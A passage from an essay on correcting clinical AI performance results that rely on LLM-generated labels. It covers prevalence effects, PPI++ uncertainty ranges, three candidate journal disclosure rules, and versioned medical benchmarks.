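The same problem could become common if journals required a range without specifying what it must cover. A team might take an LLM's error rates from another hospital, apply a formula and publish a narrow interval that meets the requirement. To make the requirement useful, journals would need to ask for expert labels from the current data, or error bounds if no such labels exist, and a sentence on what the range leaves out. Omitting the range would not solve the problem, because 27.3% alone looks even more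 precise.

Wide ranges might also lead hospitals to reject useful tools. Suppose a hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 90%, and a good detector finds 95 of 100 confirmed bleeds. The range based on the expert labels alone is about 89% to 98%, and the detector narrowly fails because the low end is below 90%. A small company may be unable to afford a larger study, and a competitor that reports only an LLM-based score with a narrow range may look more convincing.

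This is a reason to apply the requirement to all competing products, since otherwise the more careful company is at a disadvantage. Uncorrected scores can also make good tools look worse than they are, as the running example shows. When the range is wide, labeling more cases can narrow it. If the detector found 190 of 200 confirmed bleeds, its range would be 91% to 97%, and it would pass. The hospital could try the detector while radiologists label more cases, instead of treating the first range as final.

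### Whether newer LLMs make the rule unnecessary

LLMs are improving quickly, but even a labeller that is right 99% of the time needs a correction when the condition is rare. At 1% prevalence, an LLM with 99% specificity produces about as many false positive labels as there are real cases, which halves the observed sensitivity of even a perfect system.

The next table gives the observed sensitivity of a perfect system at other prevalences and specificities, with an LLM that misses no true cases.

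| LLM's specificity | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

Each tenfold drop in prevalence requires a tenfold drop in the LLM's false-positive rate to keep the distortion the same. At 1% prevalence, an LLM needs a specificity of about 99.9% to bring the observed sensitivity above 90%. By the rule of three, researchers would have to check about 3,000 true negatives without finding an error to be reasonably sure the specificity is that high.

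Better LLMs make the requirement easier to meet. The earlier chatbot example had 200 expert grades and another 2,000 from an LLM judge. If the judge had 99% sensitivity and specificity, the PPI++ range would narrow to about ±1.8 points, compared with ±4.2 from the expert grades alone. Reaching that precision with only expert grades would take nearly 1,100 of them. A team with a very accurate judge would therefore benefit from publishing its validation results.

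The objection is strongest for common outcomes and clearly worded reports, where a well-tested LLM's errors may shift the result by less than a percentage point. But researchers have to measure the error rates to know whether this applies to their study. A newer model's results on general benchmarks are weak evidence of how often it misreads one hospital's reports.

### Three possible rules

A requirement could apply to every study, only to some claims, or only to the disclosure of error rates.

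| Rule | What authors would have to do | Main advantage | Main weakness | Closest support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal correction | Correct every result based on LLM labels and give an uncertainty range | Nobody has to predict how others will use a result | Burdens small and exploratory studies | Arawjo |
| Correction for claims that guide care or purchasing | Do the same, but only for those claims | Puts the cost where errors can do the most harm | People may reuse exploratory results in decisions | Canadian AI Safety Institute, in part |
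| Minimum disclosure | Publish the LLM's errors on a random sample with expert labels | Costs less and needs little statistical expertise | Readers may not make the correction | International Network, in part |

Arawjo comes closest to proposing a universal rule. He says authors must correct any analysis that mixes human and LLM grades. His main concern is false findings in published comparisons, which can occur in any field. But if the rule applied to all clinical AI research, it would cover a team that is trying out ten prompts and has no expert labels yet. That team's work can be useful if they don't claim to have measured clinical performance.

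The Canadian AI Safety Institute says that disclosure should be proportionate to a system's risk and potential impact. This supports stricter treatment of claims that affect patients, although the institute does not propose a correction for them. Deciding which claims affect patients is difficult. MedCalc-Bench began as an academic benchmark, and Anthropic later used it to present its healthcare products. When Ye and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's figures, their results suggested that the company had used the original labels. A sensible rule would therefore require whoever makes the claim to show how accurate the labels are, including a company that cites a benchmark score for a medical product.

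The International Network supports part of a minimum rule by advising evaluators to validate automated scoring, but publishing the LLM's sensitivity and specificity is not enough for a detector. Readers also need to know whether the detector and the LLM make the same mistakes. For yes-or-no labels, eight counts from the validation sample are enough to show this. Here they are for the running example, in which radiologists labelled 1,000 of 20,000 reports:

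| Radiologists' label | LLM's label | Detector flags | Detector clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | Positive | 90 | 5 |
| Bleed | Negative | 5 | 0 |
| No bleed | Positive | 2 | 43 |
| No bleed | Negative | 43 | 812 |

Readers can use this table to check for shared errors. They can also calculate the PPI result if they have the four counts that compare the detector and the LLM on all 20,000 scans. The detector's sensitivity against the LLM's labels is 65.7% (92 out of 140) in the sample and 66.1% in the full dataset. Adding a fifth of this difference to the 95% measured with the radiologists' labels gives a corrected sensitivity of 95.1%.

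Publishing these 12 counts takes almost no extra work once the experts have labelled the sample, and it would let systematic reviewers correct results that the original team left uncorrected. Publishing them is a reasonable minimum for any clinical study that reports a tested system's performance against LLM labels. But a busy purchaser will not do the calculation, so studies meant to guide care or purchasing should also publish the corrected result and its range.

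Benchmarks need a further requirement, because other teams keep using their labels for years. Ye and colleagues recommend treating LLM-assisted benchmarks as "living documents", with numbered versions and continuing checks by physicians. Anyone who publishes a score would then have to name the version, since a change in the labels could account for part of the difference between two models' scores. Ye and colleagues also suggest accepting "unknown" as a correct answer when a case lacks the necessary information.
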